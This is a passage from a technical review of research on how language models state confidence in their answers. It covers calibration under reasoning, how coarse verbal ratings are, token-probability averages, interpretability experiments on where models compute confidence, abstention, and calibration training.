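| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on examples | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Skywork-32B, with reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

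On maths and science, ECE fell sharply, but much of the fall came from higher accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 39.4% for Qwen2.5-32B to 62.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Assuming both models' ratings were too high at every level, the average rating rose slightly, from about 0.81 to 0.84. The ratings also separated correct from incorrect answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.603 to 0.798, so higher accuracy does not explain the whole gain.

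On the two factual datasets, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B. Yoon and colleagues compared the same two models on TriviaQA and found the opposite, with an ECE of 0.042 for the reasoning model and 0.129 for the ordinary one. Question difficulty could explain the difference. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 7% of those in SimpleQA, where even moderately high ratings produce a large calibration error. The prompts and sampling settings also differed, so comparing the two studies can't confirm this explanation. AUROC on SimpleQA was almost the same for both models (0.615 and 0.611), which suggests that reasoning mainly affected how high the ratings were there.

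Refusals complicate the comparison, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE on these datasets only for questions that a model tried to answer. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions across the two datasets, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76. An ordinary model may therefore look better calibrated because it avoided the questions it was most likely to get wrong. On questions that both kinds of model attempted, ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model, 0.640 for the one trained on examples and 0.600 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Refusals thus explain only part of the gap at this size.

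DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 even on the shared factual questions (0.317 against 0.496). Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions. The harm from reasoning may therefore be limited to smaller models, but few large ones have been tested, and all of these models predate 2026.

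### What reasoning does to the probability of the answer

When a model reasons first, the probability that it gives answer a to question x is an average over every chain of reasoning z that it might write:

p(a | x) = Σ over chains z of p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

A score taken from the final answer's tokens measures only the last factor, for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that the answer is 35 and the rest conclude that it is 40. If the model then repeats its conclusion with a probability of 0.99, either answer looks almost certain, even though the overall probability of answering 35 is only about 0.60. Sampling agreement estimates this overall probability by drawing several chains, which may be why it separated right from wrong answers so well for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

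The GPT-3 results of Xiong and colleagues offer some evidence for this effect. They measured the probability of the tokens stating the answer under two prompts, one asking for several guesses and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy was 39% with several guesses and 57% with reasoning, while ECE was 0.43 and 0.38. The average probability of the answer was therefore at most 0.81 without reasoning, and about 0.95 with reasoning if the probabilities were too high at every level. Average AUROC was 0.62 without reasoning and 0.55 with it, and reasoning lowered AUROC on four of the five datasets.

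One would expect this if the result mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. However, the two prompts also differ in how many guesses they request, and GPT-3 wrote much shorter chains than current reasoning models do. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues measured only stated confidence, so their studies do not show whether long chains make the answer's token probabilities even less informative.

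## Measurements of how coarse stated confidence is

A model asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 uses only a few of the 101 possible numbers. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that the ratings were usually multiples of five and mostly between 80% and 100%. They suggested that models might be imitating people, who also tend to express confidence in round numbers. Later studies have counted the values models use, changed the scale, and tried to recover finer differences in confidence from token probabilities.

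### How few values models use

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, then rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers | Accuracy at that rating | Distinct values | ECE |
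|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 21 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 24 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 19 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 15 | 0.17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the maximum confidence rating on more than two thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those. The entropy of its ratings was 0.95 bits. Using two values equally often would give 1 bit, and using all 101 values equally often would give 6.66 bits.

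Small models' stated confidence can be even more uniform. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven open chat models on 524 TriviaQA questions, after publicly registering his hypotheses and analysis plan. On average, the models rated 91.7% of their answers 95 or higher. Using ten verbal categories instead of numbers did not help. Five of the models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, compared with 59% to 76% accuracy across models when they gave numbers. The categories prompt asked for a rating of "the answer above" and told the models not to reason or explain, which may have distracted them from answering at all.

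Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers appear in training text. Among the most probable rating tokens in two open models, they found that multiples of five held 92% to 94% of the probability. This shows that the preference exists before the model picks a token, but they did not count numbers in any training data, so its source remains untested.

### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed only the range in the prompt. They converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1, so 15 on a scale from 0 to 20 became 0.75. Task accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five scales that started at 0 and ended at a round number.

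To measure how well the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones, they used meta-d′, a statistic from psychology. It counts a rating as high if it exceeds a cut-off, here 0.9 or 0.95, and compares the share of correct answers with high ratings (H) to the share of wrong answers with high ratings (F):

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. If 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong answers have high ratings, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. A value of 0 means that the ratings do not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows averages over the six models. Dai and Wang do not report ECE for every scale.

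| Scale | meta-d′ | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 1.47 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 1.51 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 1.53 | 0.13 |
| 20–100 | 1.50 | – |
| 40–100 | 1.35 | – |
| 60–100 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| 0–97 | 1.48 | – |
| 0–73 | 1.39 | – |
| 3–38 | 1.12 | – |

The 0–20 scale did best on both measures for every model. It also spread the ratings out more. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings was 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale and 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, even though the 0–20 scale has far fewer values.

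Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 made both measures worse for all six models. The models kept their ratings close to 100 instead of spreading them over the new range. They rounded less on unusual ranges but still favored multiples of five. On the scale from 3 to 38, 58% to 68% of ratings were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 possible values are. Between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the range given in the prompt.

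The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less secure than its consistency suggests. When most ratings are 90, 95 or 100, ECE depends heavily on where the bins begin and end. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins holding equal numbers of answers, it was 0.051 and 0.048, so the improvement almost disappeared. The same happened with Llama 4 Maverick. The cut-off of 0.9 used for meta-d′ causes a similar problem. Only the top rating exceeds it on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, but on the 0–100 scale a rating of 95 does too.

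### Coarseness and overconfidence

Coarse ratings can be well calibrated. If a model used only the ratings 60% and 90%, and was right on 60% and 90% of those answers respectively, it would be perfectly calibrated. Another model might give every answer a different rating and still be 20 points too high throughout. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) therefore measures the two properties separately, using expected calibration error (ECE) for calibration, and the number of distinct ratings and their variance for how much the ratings differ.

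The two problems also need different remedies. Recalibration can lower scores that are too high, but it cannot separate two answers that have the same rating, because it gives both the same new score. Cacioli makes this argument about ratings stuck at the top of the scale.

### What ties cost

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It states 95% confidence in 70 answers, and 60 of them are correct. It states 85% confidence in the other 30, and 20 of them are correct. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, there are 1,600 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 600 pairs and the ratings tie in 800, so AUROC is 0.63, counting each tie as half.

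A finer score could raise AUROC from about 0.63 to 0.88 if it kept the two groups apart and sorted the answers perfectly within each. If the finer differences were only noise, AUROC would stay about the same. Ties limit how well a score can rank answers, but breaking them helps only if the model has more information about which answers are right.

This limit raises doubts about some of Dai and Wang's results. They report an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 0–100 scale, but on MMLU it rated 62% of its wrong answers 100, and no correct answer can rank above those. Even if the ratings below 100 sorted the remaining answers perfectly, AUROC would be at most about 0.59. The same calculation gives maximums of about 0.63 for GSM8K and 0.64 for TruthfulQA, so the average could not reach 0.79. Qwen3-30B's reported AUROC is also too high to be consistent with its other figures. Either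 some of the numbers are wrong or Dai and Wang handled ties unusually. The comparisons between scales use the same ratings and need to be repeated.

Ties also matter for selective answering, where a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. In the invented example, the system can accept all 100 answers, with 80% right, or only the 70 rated 95%, with 86% right. No threshold gives 90% accuracy or lets the system answer exactly 85 questions.

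*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which the open model Qwen3-32B labelled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and stated its confidence in each label. The model used eight different confidence ratings and gave more than half of its answers a rating of exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7% of answers.

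### The rating-token average

The written rating leaves out some of what the model has computed. Suppose a model has answered a question, its reply has reached "Confidence:", and each rating is a single token. Computing the rating-token average then takes three steps.

1. Read the probability of each possible rating as the next token. Say "80" has 0.20, "90" has 0.28 and "95" has 0.32, while the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are not ratings.
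2. Divide by the total for the ratings, which is 0.80. The probabilities become 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40.
3. Multiply each rating by its probability and add up the results: 80 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.35 + 95 × 0.40 = 89.5.

With greedy decoding, the model would write "95", the most probable rating. If the probabilities for another answer after the second step were 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the model would again write "95", but the average would be 93.5, which differs from the first answer's average.

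*ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence, obtains the probabilities in the second step by applying softmax to the logits of the rating tokens alone. Ratings that take several tokens are harder to handle. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) avoids this problem by using verbal categories that each begin with a different token, so the first token identifies the rating.

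Like P(True), this hybrid method takes the model's judgement of its answer from token probabilities. P(True) is in effect the same average with only two ratings, where "True" counts as 1 and "False" as 0.

### Amazon's test of weighted digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested a version of this average for models that write each digit as a separate token. They average the tens digit and the units digit separately:

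confidence = Σ 10d × p(tens digit = d) + Σ d × p(units digit = d), for d from 0 to 9

This is an approximation, because the probabilities for the units digit depend on which tens digit the model has written. In the first example above, the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.75 and 8 with a probability of 0.25, which contributes 87.5. After a 9, the units digit is 5 with a probability of 0.53 and otherwise 0, which adds 2.7. The result is 90.2 instead of the exact 89.5. The formula also cannot represent a rating of 100, which has three digits.

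They tested it on four classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the topics of questions and one on the relevance of products to a search. The number of distinct values per task rose from 8–12 to 630–2,227. On the film reviews described above, Qwen3-32B could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of its answers instead of 39.7%.

The main metric was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as answers are rejected from least to most confident. A larger area is better. The table gives averages over the four tasks for Qwen3-32B, with token use shown relative to asking for a label alone.

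| Score | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Rating with weighted digits | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Mean of four sampled ratings | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Rating after two guesses | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |

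Weighting the digits raised AUARC by 2.3 points over plain ratings. ECE barely changed, as expected if coarseness and overconfidence are separate problems. AUROC rose only slightly, and asking for two guesses gave better results on both AUROC and ECE. The weighted ratings are most useful for choosing a threshold precisely.

A coarser scale made little difference in this study. For Qwen3-32B, the AUARC of plain ratings was 0.716 on a 0–9 scale and 0.713 on the 0–100 scale. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a similarly small change for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 0.771 to 0.773. This is another reason not to expect much from changing the scale alone.

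### Drawing the curve between tied scores

Tied scores leave gaps in the accuracy-rejection curve, and the area under it depends on how one fills them. In the invented example with 100 answers, accuracy is 80% with nothing rejected and 86% after rejecting the 30 answers rated 85%. The remaining 70 all have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when everything is rejected.

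Many researchers connect such points with straight lines. The last line then climbs from 86% to 100%, but the system can't reach the accuracies along it. The answers rated 95% all have the same score, so the system could only reject some of them at random, which would leave accuracy at about 86%. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a stepwise curve, which stays level until the next real threshold. In this example, the area under the curve is 0.90 with straight lines and 0.84 with steps.

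Whether they filled the gaps between tied scores with straight lines or steps changed part of their ranking. Agreement among four samples had the highest AUARC of the five methods they first compared when they used straight lines (0.808), but the lowest when they used steps (0.683). Plain ratings fell from 0.758 to 0.713, while the probability of the label, which has almost no ties, stayed at 0.723. They found straight-line calculations, or code that approximates them, in several earlier studies. The AUC that Tian and colleagues report is a similar kind of area, so its value for tied scores also depends on how the gaps are filled.

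### Access to the probabilities

The rating-token average needs the probabilities of the possible ratings, which many commercial services do not provide. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not test weighted digits on Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Amazon Bedrock did not return token probabilities for it. Services that do return them usually do so only for the digits the model wrote, so the team treated the two digits as independent.

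When token probabilities are unavailable, one can sample several ratings from the model and average them. For Claude, averaging four ratings raised AUARC from 0.771 to 0.790 but used about four times as many tokens as a single rating.

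## Experiments on how models compute their stated confidence

The probabilities of the rating tokens show which ratings a model was close to writing, but not what those ratings are based on. The model might only be reporting its answer probability, so that an answer made of very probable tokens gets a high rating. Such ratings would add no information for anyone who can already read the token probabilities. Or the model might evaluate the answer separately, using information that had little influence on which tokens it picked. Three studies from 2026 examine the internals of models to find what the ratings are based on.

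### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer updates. Attention heads bring in information only from earlier tokens, so a token's activations can't depend on anything that comes after it. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's activations separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activations into probabilities for the next token.

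A linear probe predicts something, such as the rating a model will give, from a weighted sum of the activations at one token. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, and patching replaces them with activations recorded in another run.

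### The token after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, from Google DeepMind, applies these methods mainly to the company's own Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA. In a new prompt, it then saw each question with its earlier answer and rated its confidence using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any written reasoning. Gemma got 77% of the questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

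The experiments focus on the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, and on the line break right after the answer. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so if Gemma evaluated answers only on request, the line break would carry no confidence signal to change.

To find a direction for steering, the researchers took 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", and subtracted the mean activations of the second group from those of the first. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction should reflect the rating and not whether the answer was right. Adding the direction at the line break raised ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effects peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break did not change the ratings.

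For the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, so that Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was. Answers that had been rated highly now got the lowest rating. The researchers then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer and measured how much of the rating came back:

recovery = (patched rating − corrupted rating) / (original rating − corrupted rating)

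If a rating falls from 0.85 to 0.05 and patching raises it to 0.25, the recovery is 25%. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24%, compared with −1% for the next token.

To test whether the line break carries information about confidence or only the content of the answer, which later layers then evaluate, the researchers copied its activations from one question to another. Highly rated answers got lower ratings when they received activations from a low-rated answer, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Both shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings. Since the text of the question and answer stayed the same, the line break must carry something about confidence that transfers between questions.

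### How the evaluation reaches the rating

The researchers also blocked attention between chosen tokens and counted how often the first token of the rating changed. The table gives approximate results for the prompt with ten phrases.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | 10% |
| Final colon to the token after the line break (control) | 10% |
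| All later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last token of the answer | 50% |
| The same, but the line break keeps its access | 20% |
| All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but the line break keeps its access | 40% |

Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so Gemma does not compute its rating at the colon directly from the answer. Blocking the colon's access to the line break also had no effect with this prompt, probably because the information could pass through the more than a hundred tokens of instructions in between. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28.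 This second effect occurs in earlier layers, which suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

The line break is clearly one route for the information, but a good deal of the information takes other routes. When no later token could use the line break, about 80% of ratings still began with the same token. When only the line break could use the answer, 40% of ratings changed. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the line break is the dominant route.

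The paper also concludes that models compute confidence automatically while generating an answer. In the experiments, however, Gemma was reading an answer already in the prompt. The researchers argue that this makes no difference, because the same text produces the same activations. But the text differed slightly, because the prompt that originally produced the answers began with the rating instructions. The results show that when Gemma reads an answer, it evaluates it before being asked to rate it.

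The main patterns also appeared with ratings from 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers tested one reasoning model, Magistral Small, which rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Patching and swapping the line break's activations changed its ratings, but replacing them with an average did not. Using probes, the researchers found information about the rating throughout the written reasoning, especially at its end, so the model could probably get that information from the reasoning rather than the line break.

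### How much answer probability explains

The researchers tested whether ratings merely reflect answer probability by predicting each rating from the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. They measured the share of variance in the ratings that these predictions explained, which is 0% if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average rating and 100% if they are perfect.

| Used to predict the rating | Variance explained |
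|---|---|
| Mean log probability of the answer's tokens | 8.4% |
| Log probability of the least probable token | 10.1% |
| Log probability of the first token | 7.0% |
| All six summaries of the token probabilities | 10.0% |
| Activations at the line break, in addition to all six | a further 38% |

The mean log probability, which ranks answers the same way as the usual answer probability, explains a small part of the variance in the rating, and the activations add far more. The 38% figure may be too low, because a probe with a better-tuned penalty against overfitting explained about 75% of the variance from the same token.

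Even so, the 10% figure seems too low, partly because the ratings are unstable. When Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other. The realistic maximum for this comparison may therefore be well below 100%.

The form of the score also affects how much it explains, because a linear prediction from log probabilities misses any nonlinear relationship. In the DeepMind study of abstention described below, GPT-4o's probabilities explained 6.3% of the variance in its behaviour before temperature scaling and 15.3% after, although the scaling added no information about the questions.

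Finally, all six summaries are calculated from a single wording of the answer, although its synonyms may have much of the probability. A rating that reflected the combined probability of all wordings would correlate only weakly with the token probabilities of one. Comparing the ratings with how often sampled answers agree would test this explanation, but the analysis includes only token probabilities.

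More direct evidence comes from the colon just before the answer, where the activations determine the probabilities of the answer's first token. Steering, patching or averaging these activations had no effect on the rating. Together with the swap experiment, this makes it unlikely that Gemma's rating simply reports the answer's probability, though both could still depend on some of the same knowledge.

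### Components that inflate ratings

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the model components that make confidence ratings of wrong answers too high. They tested two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on questions from PopQA, NQOpen and MMLU. Each model answered a question and then, in a second round, rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

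To measure a model's preference for high ratings before it wrote one, they compared the logits of the first tokens of six high ratings and six low ones:

preference = mean logit for 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − mean logit for 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the assistant gave the correct answer. They kept only the questions where this change sharply reduced the preference for high ratings. They then estimated the importance of each connection between components by multiplying the difference in its signal between the two versions by how strongly the preference depended on that signal.

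A small part of each network accounted for most of the preference for high ratings. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce more than 70% of this preference, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of it. Qwen's most important components were mostly MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. Llama's were two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several MLP blocks in the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's ten highest-ranked components appeared in the top ten for all three datasets, as did seven of Llama's.

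Qwen seems to use mostly different components to choose an answer and to rate its confidence in it. When Zhao and colleagues used the same method to find the components behind its choice of answer, only three of the top ten were also among the top ten for its ratings. This is further evidence that the rating is not simply a report of the answer's probability.

They also tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer. Qwen had answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows the average change in the preference for high ratings when they replaced Qwen's answers with others.

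| Replacement | Example | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A correct answer lowered the preference about as much as an absurd one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to whether the model gave the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is correct. This fits the earlier experiments with supplied answers, where right and wrong options were only weakly separated.

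But a genuine evaluation based on false information could produce the same pattern. If everything in Qwen's training pointed to "architect", then "politician", "priest" and "board game" would all look wrong. This is more likely because Zhao and colleagues kept only questions where the correct answer reduced the preference for high ratings. On other questions the correct answer increased that preference, and the same method found a different set of components that included none of the original top ten. The finding therefore applies to questions where the model strongly favours a wrong answer, not to all its ratings.

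### Intervening on those components

Zhao and colleagues then changed the ten highest-ranked components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average across the conversations with correct answers. In steering, they subtracted part of the average difference between the original and altered conversations. They tried several steering strengths, and the table gives the best result for each metric.

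| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE, mean ablation | ECE, steering | Brier score before | Brier score, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.146 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
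| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

Steering greatly reduced ECE, especially on the two datasets where the models were usually wrong. Moderate steering worked best, and stronger steering often made calibration worse again. In a larger 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

The paper does not report AUROC, but its Brier scores give some idea of whether steering made the ratings more informative. If Qwen's original ratings were too high at every confidence level, its average rating minus its ECE gives an accuracy of about 17% on PopQA, 21% on NQOpen and 62% on MMLU. Giving every answer a rating equal to that accuracy would produce Brier scores of about 0.14, 0.16 and 0.23. The best scores with steering were 0.13, 0.16 and 0.26. Qwen's steered ratings were therefore little or no better than a constant rating, which suggests that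 steering mainly corrected how high the ratings were overall.

Ordinary recalibration can also reduce calibration error, without access to activations. In the four combinations where Zhao and colleagues compared the methods, Platt scaling had an ECE of 0.008 to 0.036, while steering had 0.020 to 0.103, even with the advantage of having its strength chosen on the test questions. Temperature scaling did much worse on PopQA and NQOpen, with an ECE of 0.25 to 0.30, because it can't lower a rating above 50% to the roughly 20% that would match these models' accuracy. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence that they found the right components, and it works better as evidence than as a calibration method.

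### Two scores that predict when models decline to answer

If stated confidence contains information that the answer probability doesn't, it might help predict what a model does even when the answer probability is known. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also from Google DeepMind, tests this with abstention, where a model declines to answer.

The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Models first had to choose an option, which gave an answer probability, and then rated their confidence in that choice in a separate prompt. Later they saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Both scores were collected before the option to abstain was introduced, so it could not have influenced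 them.

The raw probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers applied temperature scaling, fitted on another 1,000 questions. The last column shows each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Temperature | ECE after scaling | Accuracy without abstention | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
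| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 0.046 | 64% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 0.049 | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 0.007 | 68% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 0.078 | 66% | 44% | 71% |

For GPT-4o, the scaled probability predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. When that probability rose by 0.1, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its scaled probability was about 77%, and Gemma did so at 38%.

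Stated confidence improved predictions of later behaviour based on answer probability in all four models, and answer probability improved predictions based on stated confidence. Each score therefore contains information about the model's later behaviour that the other does not. The correlation between the two scores was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Recalibrating the stated confidence ratings with isotonic regression did not change the conclusion, so it does not depend on their poor calibration.

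The study's causal evidence is mostly about answer probability. The researchers steered Gemma along the difference between questions where its best option was much more probable than abstaining and questions where the two were closer. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. But they chose the direction partly using the probability of abstaining, so a large effect on abstention is not surprising. They did not steer along a direction based on stated confidence, so the evidence for its role in abstention is only predictive.

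In another experiment, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. If a model applied this rule to its scaled probability, then at a scaled probability of 80% it would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was also 80%. The threshold at which this happened was actually 46% for GPT-4o, 53.5% for Gemma and about 76% for DeepSeek. The models' decisions depended on both the threshold and their own confidence, but most models abstained more often than instructed.

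### More information without more accuracy

A rating can draw on information beyond the answer probability and still be worse at identifying right answers. On TriviaQA, the activations behind Gemma's ratings contained much that token probabilities did not explain, but the ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the mean log probability of the answer. In the abstention study, stated confidence was also worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

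Probes in that study point the same way. At the colon before Gemma's answer, the activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the scaled answer probability. They predicted each score much better than the other score did. Yet a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones had an AUROC of only 0.59 at this point, compared with 0.62 for the scaled probability. (Elsewhere the paper gives Gemma's scaled probabilities an AUROC of 0.81, possibly because that figure counts all four options of each question.)

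The additional information could include how familiar a topic seems, how plausible an answer sounds, or a habit of giving high ratings. Only some of this would help identify errors. The variance figures can't show which, because they measure how well one can predict the rating, not whether the answer is correct.

The evidence is also narrow, since experiments on activations require open models, and most of the experiments used short answers without written reasoning. Magistral was the only reasoning model tested, and the source of its ratings was more spread out than in the other models. Larger reasoning models may rely even more on what they have written.

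### Whether P(True) uses the same evaluation

P(True) also has a model judge an answer already in the prompt. If two prompts are identical up to and including the line break after the answer, the activations there are identical too, even if one prompt then asks for a percentage and the other for "True" or "False". The model could therefore use the evaluation found at the line break for both scores.

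Neither *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* nor *Wired for Overconfidence* tests whether P(True) uses it. Some of the earlier results would fit a shared source for P(True) and stated confidence. Both rose when an answer moved to the assistant's turn, and they were about equally poor at identifying the Qwen reasoning model's errors on SimpleQA. But similar prompts could produce similar scores without a shared source.

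The swap experiment could directly test whether a model's stated rating and its probability of "True" draw on the same evaluation. Researchers could copy the line-break activations from a highly rated answer to a low-rated one, then measure the probability of "True" instead of the rating. If that probability also rose, the two scores would share at least part of their evaluation. Differences in calibration might then arise later in the network, for instance in the components that make high numbers more likely, which may or may not do the same for the word "True".

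## Training studies that teach models to state calibrated confidence

Stated confidence is often too high, takes only a few values and separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. These problems could be lasting limits of written ratings, or models may never have learned to give good ones. *ConfTuner* points out that ordinary training does not explicitly teach a model to state calibrated confidence. Preference training can also push ratings up, and removing the reward's bias toward high ratings lowered them without making them much more informative. A more direct approach is to train a model on whether its answers were correct.

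Training a model to state calibrated confidence requires known correct answers, and so does recalibration. If a study uses those answers to improve only stated confidence, a lower error does not show that stated confidence is better than token probabilities.

### GPT-3 and arithmetic in 2022

Lin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a base model now several generations old. They fine-tuned it on addition and subtraction questions, divided into types by operation, number of digits and number format. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. If it got 19% of one type right, the target was "19%" for all its answers to that type, including the correct ones. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed, so only its confidence could improve.

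They also trained P(True) on the same questions, using the correctness of each answer as the label, but did not train answer probability. The table shows the mean squared error (the Brier score multiplied by 100) on two unfamiliar sets of questions. The constant is the single rating that worked best on the training questions.

| Score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
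| Stated confidence, numbers | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Stated confidence, five words | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| P(True), trained | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence did best on questions with several right answers, where answer probability is split among them. These questions were also much easier for GPT-3. The results for the constant imply that it got about 26% of the training questions right, 58% of the questions with several answers, and 18% of the multiplication and division questions. P(True) stayed near its training level, so it was far too low on the questions with several answers. Lin and colleagues suspect overfitting. When training stated confidence, they could stop once the squared error on individual answers stopped falling, but their setup offered no such check for P(True).

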